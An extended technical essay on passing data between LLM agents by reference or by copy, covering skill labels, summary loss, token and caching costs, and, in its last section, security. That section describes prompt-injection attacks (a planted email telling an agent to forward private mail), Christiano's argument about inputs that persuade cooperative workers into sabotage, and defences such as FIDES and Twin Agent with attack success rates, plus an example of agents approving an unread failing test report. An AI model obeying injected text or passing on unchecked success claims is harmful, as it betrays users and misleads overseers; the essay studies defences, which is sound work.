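Agents ignored the skill in 56 per cent of cases when they weren't told to use it, and used it more than 95 per cent of the time when they were. But agents told that they must use the skill read the documentation first and overlooked parts of the project. In one test they wrote the right page but missed a necessary change to a settings file. Agents told to explore the project first and then use the skill got both right.

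The index took up 8 kilobytes and listed folders and file names, so the agents still had to open the files. Vercel's theory is that it helped because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look anything up. An index also shows more than a description does, since a list of file names may include what the agent is about to write, while "Documentation for Next.js" gives it little reason to stop and read. The test was small and run by the company that makes Next.js, and a full index of a large archive wouldn't fit in 8 kilobytes.

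Many labels in use are much worse than these. Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which 26.4 per cent of skills sampled from public code repositories had no description that would help an agent choose them, and a second in which 46.3 per cent of the skills in one marketplace shared a name with another skill. They also cite a test with 80,000 skills in which search systems were 37 to 44 percentage points less accurate when they searched only the labels instead of the full text. Lee and colleagues have designed a study of 20,400 trials that varies names and descriptions separately.

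### The wrong file, or the wrong part of it

An agent that opens a reference may still miss what it needs. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), a model had to pick a helpful skill over a similar alternative. In 466 attempts, it picked the helpful skill 298 times and the alternative 77 times, so it was wrong about a fifth of the time when it picked one of the two. Most of the other attempts failed because the model ran out of room before it finished its answer.

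A case in *Group of Skills* (2026) shows that an agent can open the right file and still miss the part it needs. Two systems gave GPT-5.4 the same spreadsheet skills for a task about protein data. One showed it the start of the main skill file, which covered formatting and mentioned recalculation only in the description. The agent wrote correct formulas but never ran the script that calculates their values, so the checking program found 0 of 100 cells filled. With the other system, the agent passed all six tests. A reviewer of the failed run would have seen that the agent had opened the right skill.

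In the water-chemistry test, likewise, some GPT models answered from their own output file and never opened the authoritative report.

### Two facts that matter only together

Suppose someone asks who told the police about Nora. The postman seals a letter with green wax on page 95, and a police inspector scrapes green wax off his desk on page 260. Neither page mentions an informer, but together they point to the postman.

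If a summariser leaves out the wax, no later worker can recover it. *KVMem* (2026) puts the general argument in symbols. Let *C* be the summariser, and let *H*₁ and *H*₂ be two different histories with the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

A reader of the summary must then give the same answer in both cases, even when the correct answers differ. For example, *H*₁ might be the novel with green wax on page 95 and *H*₂ the same novel with red wax, both summarized as "The postman writes a letter". The argument proves that such losses are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

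A reference keeps both pages word for word, but its label is also a summary, so the same argument applies to it. The labels "page 95: the postman writes a letter" and "page 260: the inspector tidies his desk" are the same whether the wax is green or red, so a worker who sees only the labels makes the same decision about which pages to open. The full text helps only if the worker opens both pages, because green wax on one page means nothing without the other.

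A worker who opens 20 of the 400 pages at random has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing page 95, but only a 1 in 420 chance of seeing both it and a particular second page. Comparing every pair of pages would take 79,800 comparisons.

An index made before anyone asks the question can do better. Workers read each page once and list every person and object on it, and a program then finds the objects that appear on more than one page. After 400 readings, the program finds that green wax links the postman and the inspector. The workers must be thorough, but they don't have to judge whether the wax matters. However, the two who read about the wax must describe it in the same words. If page 260 has "a greenish smear" and its reader lists only that, the program finds no match. Recursive language models did well at pairing up lines, but that task is easier because the question states which property to match.

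### Instructions read without their background

An agent can also open the right skill and misunderstand it. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines 125 cases in which a skill caused an agent to fail a task. Only two involved a skill that didn't apply. In 86 cases the skill was on topic but led the agent to get part of the task wrong or leave it out, often because the agent took an example or a default setting as a requirement. In one case, the agent reported a ratio instead of the percentage the task asked for.

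The skill's author knew which values were only examples but did not record this in the file. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents misapplied or ignored guidance in 10.0 per cent of runs with skills, against 0.8 per cent of runs without them. A summary written for the task could have left out the irrelevant defaults, so here the complete text can do worse than a selection from it.

### Do agents need each other's full traces?

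One response is to give each worker the author's background as well as the author's output. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for this in a June 2025 post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, the first principle is to share full agent traces, not just individual messages. A trace is the complete record of what an agent read, asked and did.

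*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a conversation with Yan, includes his example of two subagents building a copy of the game *Flappy Bird*. One makes a background that looks like *Mario*, and the other makes a bird that belongs in a different game. Passing both files by reference would deliver every pixel to the agent that puts the game together, but the parts still wouldn't match. Neither subagent wrote down its decision about style, because neither knew it was making one. Yan's second principle is that actions carry decisions like this, and that agents working in parallel will make conflicting ones.

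Yan therefore preferred one agent, or several working in sequence, each seeing everything the previous ones had done. This runs into the context limit on long tasks. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history, which brings back the problem of deciding what to keep. Full traces can also reduce accuracy. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported falls of 13.9 to 85 per cent as context grows, even when everything relevant is still there.

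Anthropic published its account of a multi-agent research system the day after Yan's post. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's subagents search and read, and a subagent that only reads makes few decisions that could clash with another's. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI uses Anthropic's result to argue that parallel work brings large gains on many tasks, and expects developers to train models to start and coordinate copies of themselves. Cosine, a competitor of Cognition, answers Yan more bluntly in *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, reporting that its own team of agents scored 72 per cent on a set of freelance programming jobs. That shows that such a team can do well, but not how it would do with full traces.

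Another objection is that traces are mostly clutter. In July 2026, theahura (2026) reported in *Agentics* that letting agents search the transcripts of their previous sessions didn't help on software tasks, provided they had other context. This surprised theahura, whose company had built a product on the opposite belief. Yan, though, was concerned with agents working on the same job, which this finding doesn't cover.

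In April 2026 Cognition changed its position and held that a narrower class of multi-agent systems works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one thread makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the new post, reports that one of the most successful designs contradicts Cognition's original principle. One agent writes code and another reviews it without seeing the first one's trace. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58 per cent of them severe.

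Cognition's explanation is that the reviewer has a short context and has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it questions things the writer took for granted, including bad instructions from the user. The writer, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which complaints to act on.

In a second design, a small model asks a larger one for help, and Cognition found it best to give the larger model a copy of the small model's entire context. An adviser needs to know the reasoning it has to continue, whereas a reviewer is more useful if it hasn't followed it.

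Traces can also be passed by reference. In Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), a coordinating Devin splits a large task among other Devins, which each start with a fresh context. It can open their full records to see where they got stuck. This works for a coordinator with a specific question, but it would not have helped with the *Flappy Bird* clone, because an agent drawing a bird has no reason to open the record of an agent drawing pipes. Decisions that all agents must share have to be visible to them from the start, like the style guide that the tensor-network team's coordinator put into each subagent's context. According to ZenML, Cognition has not solved the remaining case, where a subagent discovers something halfway through that should change what the others are doing.

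## What each expansion costs in calls, tokens and time

A language model usually needs an extra call to open a reference. The model writes a request, a program fetches the text, and the model runs again with the text in view. A worker given a pasted copy doesn't need that call. References therefore save resources only if enough of the data is never opened, and a short formula gives the threshold.

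### Copying against referring

Suppose a coordinator has *S* tokens of data for *k* workers. Pasting the data into every worker's instructions uses *kS* tokens. The coordinator could instead send each worker a reference, with its label, of *r* tokens. A worker opens it with probability *q*, reads a fraction *f* of the data, and uses *o* further tokens on the opening itself. The expected totals are

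$$\text{copying} = kS \qquad\qquad \text{referring} = k\,\bigl(r + q\,(fS + o)\bigr)$$

Copying a 50,000-token report to eight workers uses 400,000 tokens. Suppose each worker instead gets a 100-token reference, and each opening adds 2,000 tokens of overhead. If a quarter of the workers open the report and read a fifth of it, each opening uses 12,000 tokens, the average worker uses 100 + 0.25 × 12,000 = 3,100, and all eight use 24,800. If every worker reads the whole report, the total is 416,800, which is 16,800 more than copying.

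Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even point. Referring is cheaper as long as

$$q < \frac{S - r}{fS + o}$$

If workers who open the report read all of it, the limit is 49,900 ÷ 52,000, or 96 per cent. If they read only a fifth, the limit is above 100 per cent, so the reference uses fewer tokens even when every worker opens it. For a 500-token note, the limit is 400 ÷ 2,500, so pasting uses fewer tokens if more than about one worker in six will read the note.

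The formula counts every token once and at the same price. Neither is true of a model that works in many steps.

### Reading the same text again

An agent's software sends the whole conversation to the model at every call. If a worker opens the report in 25 pieces of 2,000 tokens, one after another, the call after the first piece contains 2,000 tokens of the report, the next contains 4,000, and the last contains 50,000. Together these calls send 650,000 tokens of the report, of which 600,000 are repeats. For a report of *S* tokens opened in *n* equal pieces, the repeats total *S*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

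Pasted text is also re-read on every call. A worker that starts with the report in its instructions and makes 20 more calls for other reasons re-reads a million tokens. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, measured re-reading in 857 Claude Code sessions run by one heavy user. In the median main session, the model processed each byte of tool output about 84 times, compared with about 13 times for subagents, which finish sooner.

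Mason concluded that software should drop a text from the conversation unless the model will need it on the next turn. A 5,000-token file that stays for 20 turns uses 100,000 tokens, whereas reopening it once uses 5,000. But that rule is based on every token costing the same, and providers now charge far less for re-reading text already in the conversation.

### What prompt caching changes

While a model processes a prompt, it computes internal states for each token. With prompt caching, the provider saves these states and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Any change stops the reuse from that point on, even if the text after it is the same.

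Per million tokens, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for ordinary input, $10 for cache writes, $0.40 for cache reads and $40 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices for Claude Fable 5.2, but only $0.20 for cache reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets five-minute cache writes at 1.25 times the input price, which is also $10. The table applies these prices to the worker who opens the report in 25 pieces.

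| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, 50,000 tokens written to the cache | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Re-reading, 600,000 tokens from the cache | $0.24 | $0.12 |
| Total | $0.74 | $0.62 |
| The same 25 openings without caching | $5.20 | $5.20 |
| Whole report pasted into a single call | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Caching also reverses the result of Mason's example. On Astra, keeping the 5,000-token file for 20 turns costs 4 cents, while reopening it costs 5 cents plus the extra call. Dropping the file also adds cost because it changes the middle of the conversation. When Mason's software replaced 12 turns with a short summary, the provider had to reprocess about 105,000 tokens on the next call, so Mason advised making such changes in batches. However, kept text still takes up room in the window and may distract the model.

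Copying to several workers gets cheaper as well. Suppose all eight prompts begin with the report, followed by each worker's own instructions. On Astra, the first worker pays 1.25 times the ordinary price for the report and the other seven pay a twentieth of it, so the eight copies cost as much as 80,000 ordinary tokens instead of 400,000. In the original example, referring then costs about a third as much as copying, instead of a sixteenth.

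The next table shows the highest share of workers who can open a reference before pasting the text becomes cheaper, if everyone who opens it reads it all.

| Size of the data | Uncached copies | Cached copies, eight workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 48% | 8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 83% | 16% |
| 50,000 tokens | 96% | 19% |

With enough workers, copying the report can cost less than passing a reference to it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. At Astra's prices, a thousand cached copies of the report would cost the equivalent of 2,560 ordinary tokens each, against 3,100 per worker for a reference that a quarter of workers open. But every worker would have to read 50,000 tokens, and the saving would be only a fraction of a cent per worker.

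The discount also depends on timing. If eight workers start at the same instant, they may all find the cache empty and pay the write price. OpenAI lets a program fill the cache in advance with a request that produces no output. But the saved states are stored on individual machines, and requests beyond about 15 a minute may go to machines that don't have them. Entries also expire. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes by default, and Anthropic keeps them for five minutes at its cheaper write price.

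Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The cache supplied 95.7 per cent of input tokens. Most misses happened because the cache entry expired while a person was reading or typing, and misses made the models process 3.8 times as many tokens afresh as were new. Re-reading cached tokens made up 59.5 per cent of the estimated cost, even at the discounted price, while new input made up 29.2 per cent and output 11.2 per cent.

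At these prices, an overhead of 2,000 tokens corresponds to a worker on Astra that has 20,000 tokens in view and writes a 200-token request. Re-reading the context costs as much as 1,000 ordinary input tokens, and so does writing the request, because output is five times the price of input. In the TraceLab sessions, the median call re-read 119,000 tokens and wrote 214, which would make the overhead about 7,000 tokens. Opening a file late in a long session can therefore cost more than three times as much as opening it in a fresh subagent.

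### Text that the model has to write out

The formula applies when software pastes the data into each worker's instructions. If the coordinating model types the data instead, the provider charges for it as output. Typing the report out for eight workers takes 400,000 output tokens, or $16, while eight 100-token references cost about 3 cents. Codex wrote about 61 tokens a second in the TraceLab sessions, so typing each copy of the report at that speed would take nearly 14 minutes.

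In an example from Anthropic, an agent attaches a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. The transcript enters the model's context as the result of one tool call, and the model then writes it all out again as input to the next. For a two-hour meeting, this may add 50,000 tokens, which keeping the transcript in a program variable would avoid.

### Waiting for one opening after another

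Each call also brings a delay before the model produces its first token. If that delay is *L* and opening number *i* takes *t*ᵢ seconds to fetch its text, then *n* openings and a final answer involve these waits:

$$\text{in sequence: } (n+1)L + \sum_i t_i \qquad\qquad \text{all at once: } 2L + \max_i t_i$$

Zhu and colleagues estimated *L* at 3.1 seconds for Codex. At that rate, a worker waits about 81 seconds if it opens 25 pieces of a file one by one, and about 6 seconds if it requests all 25 in one reply, since reading a local file takes almost no time. The worker writes the same 25 requests either way, but requesting them together also avoids the 600,000 tokens of re-reading, because all the pieces arrive at once.

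A worker can open several references in parallel only if it knows which ones it needs before reading any of them. If a book is stored as a linked list, the worker has to read it in sequence. A table of contents lets it open several chapters at once, but it still can't look up who else wanted Nora's letters until someone finds out about the letters. In the TraceLab sessions, agents made an average of 1.2 tool calls per model call, so they mostly opened things one at a time.

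Running tool calls from a script can reduce the waiting. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which of 20 team members have overspent their travel budgets. Calling tools one by one, the model would request each person's expenses and receive more than 2,000 items. Instead, it writes a script that fetches all the expenses in parallel, adds them up and returns the two or three names. A script that makes 20 tool calls avoids at least 19 model calls.

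### Measured savings

The clearest measurements come from systems that pass data from one tool to another. Labate, Azevedo and colleagues at IBM, in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025), wrapped each tool so that it stored large results in memory and gave the model a path to them. When the model passed the path to another tool, the wrapper fetched the data. Their agent had to extract the ingredients from a safety data sheet, using one tool to read the PDF and another to find the ingredients. They ran it 50 times with paths and 50 times without.

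Tool descriptions tell a model what each tool does and how to call it. According to Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026), the descriptions for dozens of tools take up more than 15,000 tokens and are re-sent with every call. Anthropic tested a setup in which the model starts with only a search tool and loads the three to five descriptions it needs. Anthropic also measured how many tokens research tasks used when code handled the tool results. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, compared ordinary tool calls with code in a web-browsing test using GPT-4.1.

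| What the system kept out of the context | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the data sheet (Labate and colleagues) | 6,411 | 842 |
| Descriptions of 50 or more tools (Anthropic) | 77,000 | 8,700 |
| Intermediate results in research tasks (Anthropic) | 43,588 | 27,297 |
| Descriptions and results in web browsing (AIMultiple) | 775,000 | 175,000 |

The data-sheet task also finished in 11 seconds instead of 43. In a second task at IBM, the model had to generate a grid of 2,097,152 numbers describing a molecule and pass it to a search for similar molecules. With a reference to the grid, the run took 34 seconds and used about 1,200 tokens. Pasting the grid would have used about 20.8 million tokens, more than any current context window can hold, so the task was only possible with a reference. Both tasks suit references unusually well because the model never needs to read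 the data itself.

In AIMultiple's test, the model wrote 2.2 times as many output tokens because it had to write the code, but AIMultiple estimated that the total cost still fell by about 70 per cent. Such savings shrink as caching gets cheaper. At Astra's price for cached tokens, leaving out 68,300 tokens of tool descriptions saves less than 3 cents per call. The gain in accuracy may matter more. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries when it loaded descriptions on demand.

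Keeping results in files also makes sessions last longer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that moves any tool result of more than 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, out of the conversation. Its sessions typically overflowed the context window after 30 to 40 turns, compared with 15 to 20 before this change.

### Fewer tokens and a higher bill

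Cutting text from a conversation can raise the bill. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) uses the actual bills from about 2,900 Claude Code runs on 103 tasks. The most aggressive setup compressed tool results before the model saw them. This cut those tokens by 38.4 per cent, but the bill rose by 6.8 per cent. The agent sometimes searched again for what the compression had removed, or took extra turns to work out what had happened, and on each turn the model re-read the rest of the conversation.

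Tool results also accounted for only 3.3 per cent of the cost, so cutting them by 38.4 per cent could save at most about 1.3 per cent of the total. The standing instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about 75 per cent. However, the runs averaged only 4.5 turns, and tool results make up a larger share of long sessions. In Mason's sessions, they made up 79 per cent of the conversation.

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues deleted parts of agents' earlier turns in 9,400 runs on software repair tasks. The agents still performed well as long as the latest two turns stayed intact, and in 37 of 42 comparisons they solved about as many tasks as before. But they fetched deleted material again at up to 7.5 times the usual rate. If all input tokens cost the same, deletion was cheaper than leaving the conversation intact in 26 of the 42 comparisons.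 With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it was cheaper in none. Cached tokens cost even less with Astra and Fable 5.2, which strengthens the case for leaving the conversation intact.

These studies removed or compressed text as it entered a conversation or afterward. A reference that a worker never opens avoids the cache problem because its text never enters the conversation. When the worker opens it, the software adds the content at the end, and everything before it stays in the cache.

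An agent can also get stuck reopening the same files. In one of Mason's sessions, 681 turns long, the software removed content 680 times and the model requested it again 659 times. The work needed more files at once than the software's rule allowed in the conversation, so the same files were repeatedly removed and restored until the session hit the provider's rate limit. Mason's remedy is to keep a file in the conversation once the model has requested it a second time.

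The values of *q* and *f* vary a lot between runs, so the formula gives only an average. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs on a problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, and that agents in expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same file. *TokenCast* (2026) cites differences of up to 30 times for the same task. The costs of recursive language models were similarly uneven. Higher spending doesn't reliably lead to success. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarises evidence that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. A cap on each worker's spending, like the operation budgets in Christiano's scheme, limits how much a bad run can spend.

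### A shorter copy instead of a reference

A coordinator can also send every worker the data in a more compact form. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) compared ordinary prose messages between agents with structured ones, which have labelled fields for the type of task, the instruction and the expected form of the answer. Structured messages used 37 per cent fewer tokens per task (765 instead of 1,215) and took 14 seconds instead of 24. A model acting as judge scored the answers about the same, at 5.5 out of 10 for prose and 5.7 for structured messages. The test covered only 20 tasks for each format, and the workers were small models running on a single computer.

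For short messages, a compact copy uses fewer tokens than a reference. Suppose a quarter of the workers would open a reference to a 1,215-token message and read it all. The average worker then uses 100 + 0.25 × 3,215, or about 900 tokens, compared with 765 for the compact copy. If compact copies saved the same 37 per cent at every length, the reference would use fewer tokens for messages longer than about 1,600 tokens. For the 50,000-token report, eight compact copies would still use 252,000 tokens, ten times as many as the references. Prakash's structure tidied up short instructions, and a long report probably wouldn't shrink as much without losing detail.

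### Choosing piece size, labels and what to preload

**Piece size.** Small pieces mean many openings, and large pieces bring in text that nobody asked for. Suppose a worker needs a passage of *a* tokens somewhere in a document that is cut into pieces of *p* tokens. The passage touches about 1 + *a*/*p* pieces, and each one costs *p* + *o*, so the total is

$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{p}\right)(p + o)$$

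which is lowest when *p* = √(*ao*). With a passage of 2,000 tokens and an overhead of 2,000, the best size is 2,000 tokens and the worker uses 8,000. Pieces ten times smaller and pieces ten times larger both push the cost up to 24,200. The higher overhead of a long session calls for larger pieces, about 3,700 tokens if the overhead is 7,000. If the worker can request several pieces in one reply, they share the overhead and smaller pieces do better.

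Splitting the report into smaller pieces also makes its table of contents longer. At 20 tokens a line, the table takes 500 tokens for 25 pieces and 5,000 for 250. Every worker reads the table, even if they open none of the pieces.

Every worker has to read the label, but a good one prevents unnecessary openings. If an opening uses 12,000 tokens, adding 100 tokens to the label breaks even when it prevents one opening per 120 workers. Mason's software leaves a label with the file's path and size and an instruction to read the file again if the model needs the content. One model that resumed a session full of these labels reopened the files it needed without further instructions. For tools, Anthropic recommends a specific name such as search_customer_orders, with a description of what the tool searches by and returns, over query_db_orders with the description "Execute order query". The formula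 leaves out wrong answers from workers who should have opened a file and didn't, so it can make a label that discourages opening look better than it is.

Very short material, and material that nearly every worker will read in full, should be preloaded into the prompt. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and deferring the rest, and expects deferring to help most when the tool descriptions exceed 10,000 tokens. Deferring helps little when there are fewer than ten tools or when every session uses all of them.

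Shared material should come first in the prompt and stay the same, so that every worker can reuse it from the cache. OpenAI caches the opening of a prompt only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long, so a longer prompt can be cheaper than a shorter one. For ten requests on a model that charges a tenth of the price for cached tokens, 221 tokens of shared instructions cost slightly more than the same instructions extended to 1,024 tokens, so a table of contents may fit at no extra cost.

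## Leaving content unopened as a protection, and as a risk

One reason Christiano valued unopened pointers is that they protect workers from text that might trick or manipulate them. But a worker who never opens a pointer also can't notice anything wrong with the text behind it.

### Why a narrow view might protect a worker

Christiano makes the case for protection in *Universality and security amplification*. He was worried about inputs that make a cooperative worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Random lapses are easier to deal with. If a worker goes wrong once in a million days, nine others can outvote that worker. But if all ten read the same clever argument, it may persuade all ten. His alternative is to split the input up:

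1. Some inputs mislead a worker every time, so asking several workers and taking a vote doesn't help.
2. Simple enough inputs are all safe.
3. Workers can break any question into subquestions that simple, and pointers let them do it without anyone reading the whole.
4. If every worker cooperates, the tree as a whole does too.
5. So an input has to be more complex to mislead the tree than to mislead one worker.

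Christiano would then build trees whose workers are themselves trees. The simplest harmful input would get more complex each time, until nobody could find one.

Limiting how much a worker sees doesn't make every input safe. Using only 26 letters and a space, somebody could write about 10⁵⁷² different messages of 400 characters, far too many to check. Christiano therefore measured complexity by how hard a question is to hit on by chance. Imagine a person who makes up questions at random, using every method they can think of, and let µ(*Q*) be the probability that they come up with question *Q*. Its complexity is

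$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

so ordinary questions are simple and strange ones are complex. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds produce about two million a year. Christiano guessed that people looking for harmful questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing at random, which would make it feasible to test whether 100 million random questions contain a harmful one. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between the trouble would start.

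The argument also needs subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose the imaginary person spends half the time inventing a question and then picking one of its *N* subquestions. If *M* equally likely questions *Q* all lead to the same subquestion *Q*′, then

$$\mu(Q') > \frac{M}{2N}\,\mu(Q)$$

and *Q*′ is simpler than *Q* whenever *M* is at least 2*N*. With 16 subquestions per question, at least 32 different questions have to lead to it. Pointers make this easy. "When did #1 happen?" could come from a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or any other event, whereas "When did Nora learn about the police search?" could come only from questions about one novel. Christiano was sure that somebody would find a better definition of complexity than this one.

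Christiano also gave an example of a tree of workers that is uncooperative even though each worker cooperates. One worker asks "What does the user want?", receives #1, a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to #1?" Both questions are sensible, but together they start a search for whatever scores highest on a description that may be slightly wrong, and nobody checks whether the user would approve. To avoid this, workers would have to know which kinds of search are dangerous, which Christiano considered an unsolved theoretical problem.

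### Hiding the question too

A worker who leaves the novel closed still reads the question about it, and the question itself may be misleading. Meta-execution deals with this by adding a level. To choose the next step in a workspace, the program starts a second tree with the question "What action should we take in context #1?" instead of showing anyone the workspace. Here #1 stands for the entire workspace, broken down into nested pointers as far as single words and letters.

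Suppose the workspace contains "Why did Nora crash the car in this novel?" A worker in the second tree asks "What kind of question is in #1?" and gets the answer "It asks for the cause of #2 in the book #3." The worker replies with the action "Ask: Where in #3 does #2 happen?", and the program adds that subquestion to the original workspace. The worker has chosen a sensible step without learning that the question is about a car crash, and the other workers have read only separate words of the question, never the whole sentence.

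Christiano imagined a person who malfunctions on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". If workers take in a message one word at a time and build its meaning from pointers, they can understand it without anyone seeing the phrase. A worker might still think of the phrase while putting the meaning together, so Christiano suggested workers vary their wording at random, which would make it hard for an outsider to force a particular phrase on them.

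Leaving content unopened protects less well against a persuasive but wrong argument, because a worker eventually has to judge it. Christiano hoped that workers could judge each step in the form "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" and so catch steps that sound convincing only in their original wording. He acknowledged that a wrong argument might still pass. He later added a note that meta-execution can't provide this protection on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

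The added level also requires many more workers, because every change to a workspace now takes a tree of workspaces. If choosing an action takes 50 workers and the question about Nora takes 40 actions, the answer takes 2,000 workers.

### Skills that people can't break into steps

Wei Dai objected that some skills, such as translation, are lost when a task is split up. A person who has learned French can translate a new sentence without being able to explain how. The skill depends on seeing the whole sentence, so workers who each see a piece of it can't use what they know.

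Dai and Christiano discussed a sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". It can mean that some of the undisciplined children fidgeted and others didn't, or that the class had some undisciplined children, who all fidgeted. In Christiano's method, workers split the sentence in two, list the possible meanings of each half, and judge how plausible each combination is. This produces the first meaning, but he wasn't sure it would produce the second unless the workers also searched a very large collection of sentences for similar uses.

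Christiano answered the objection by accepting the loss and splitting the work anyway. The translations get worse, and after enough rounds of splitting the workers may know no French at all and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He thought this might be acceptable if enough such workers together could still reason their way to anything, and could relearn French from books and French speakers. But relearning it from books means reading long texts, which brings back some of the risk.

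Dai thought that safety might be one of the lost skills. People can't fully explain how they work out what someone means by a request or would object to. Workers without that knowledge would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. Christiano hoped that workers could begin with little of this knowledge, as long as they avoided dangerous kinds of search and the tree became more competent as it grew. Both wanted experiments, but nobody has run one that settles the question.

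### Instructions hidden in what an agent opens

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as a language-model agent obeying instructions in data it was only meant to read. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails, and one of them tells the agent to forward private messages to a stranger. Web pages and shared files can also contain such instructions, so an agent takes a risk whenever it opens something an outsider could have written.

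In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed a defence that uses two models. A planner decides what to do and calls the tools, but leaves all untrusted text to a reader that can't call any tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version the team built at Microsoft. FIDES keeps untrusted tool results in variables and gives the planner only their names.

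| Request | What the planner does | Untrusted text the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Send my top three emails to a colleague | Passes on the variable that holds them | None |
| Send a summary of them | Has the reader write the summary into a second variable, then passes that on | None |
| Do today's tasks from my to-do app | Opens the list | The whole list |

For the first two requests, the same series of tool calls works whatever the emails contain. For the third, the right tool calls depend on what is in the list, so the planner has to learn something about it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a limit of the two-model design, which can't carry out a task when the necessary steps are written in the untrusted data.

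FIDES lets the planner open a variable. The program labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and once the planner has read untrusted text, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted too. A separate check then blocks risky actions, such as sending an email to an outside address. The planner can avoid this by asking the reader a question with a fixed form of answer. A yes or no can carry only one bit of influence, so a rule may allow it where it would forbid free text.

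Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. With the rules switched off, attacks got through even though it still used variables. Under strict rules, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1 (both 2024 models). The ordinary agent does badly under these rules because it can no longer act once it reads anything untrusted. Without the rules, the extra work of handling variables made FIDES 6.3 per cent less successful than the ordinary agent.

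### Short hints instead of the full text

Software repair doesn't fit a fixed plan, because an agent has to see the result of each step before choosing the next. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets the reader send the acting agent a short hint at each step. The reader sees the untrusted text and everything the acting agent has done so far, so the hint needs to contain only what is missing for the next step. Hints were limited to 100 characters (about 17 words) for software repair and 200 characters for AgentDojo. A second model also screens them for suspicious content.

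| Test and setup | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2, one agent reads and acts | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2, reader can't send anything | 0% | 0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2, hints | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one agent reads and acts | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, planning before reading | 30.9% | 0% |
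| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hints | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The zero for a silent reader is expected, since the acting agent never finds out what the bug is. CaMeL, which plans before reading, also had fewer retries than its designers allow, and they reported about 35 per cent. With hints, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent in the messaging app Slack but rose in the other three areas.

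This is close to a test of Christiano's claim that simple inputs are safe. Hu and colleagues assume that it takes a long text to mislead the strongest models. As they raised the character limit from 50 towards 200, the acting agent became more useful but also easier to mislead. The argument predicts this trend, though they measured usefulness on only 20 tasks. Hints of 50 or 100 characters roughly doubled the cost of a repair.

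They also tried attacks designed by someone who knew how the system worked. As they had expected, these attacks succeeded against the reader every time, and the acting agent then did the harmful thing in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7 per cent). When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, it never happened again. The failures look like random lapses that repetition and voting can fix, but Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and small risks add up over a long job. If one hint in a thousand did harm, a job with 100 hints would go wrong almost 10 per cent of the time.

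### Approving a report that nobody read

Separating the two models stops untrusted text from determining the planner's actions, but it doesn't make the text true. If an email contains a false invoice, a planner that passes the amount to a payment tool without reading it will pay the wrong sum, even though it followed its plan.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose a subagent saves a file called test_report.md and labels it "Results of the test run: all passed". The subagent wrote the label in advance and never changed it, but the file contains one line, "Could not start the tests: missing library". The coordinator sends the path and the label to a reviewer, who has to approve the release. The reviewer assumes the coordinator has looked at the file, and the coordinator assumes the reviewer will, so the reviewer gives approval without either of them having opened it.

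One remedy is to control who writes the labels. In *SPA* (2026), a planner works with stored files that a separate model reads. The planner attaches two notes to each step that calls a tool or the reading model, one giving the reason for the step and the other describing what the result stands for. It writes both from trusted text, so an outsider can't slip a false description into them. But a planner that hasn't seen the result can only describe what it should be. It can safely label a file "Results of the test run", but "all passed" has to come from someone who has read the file.

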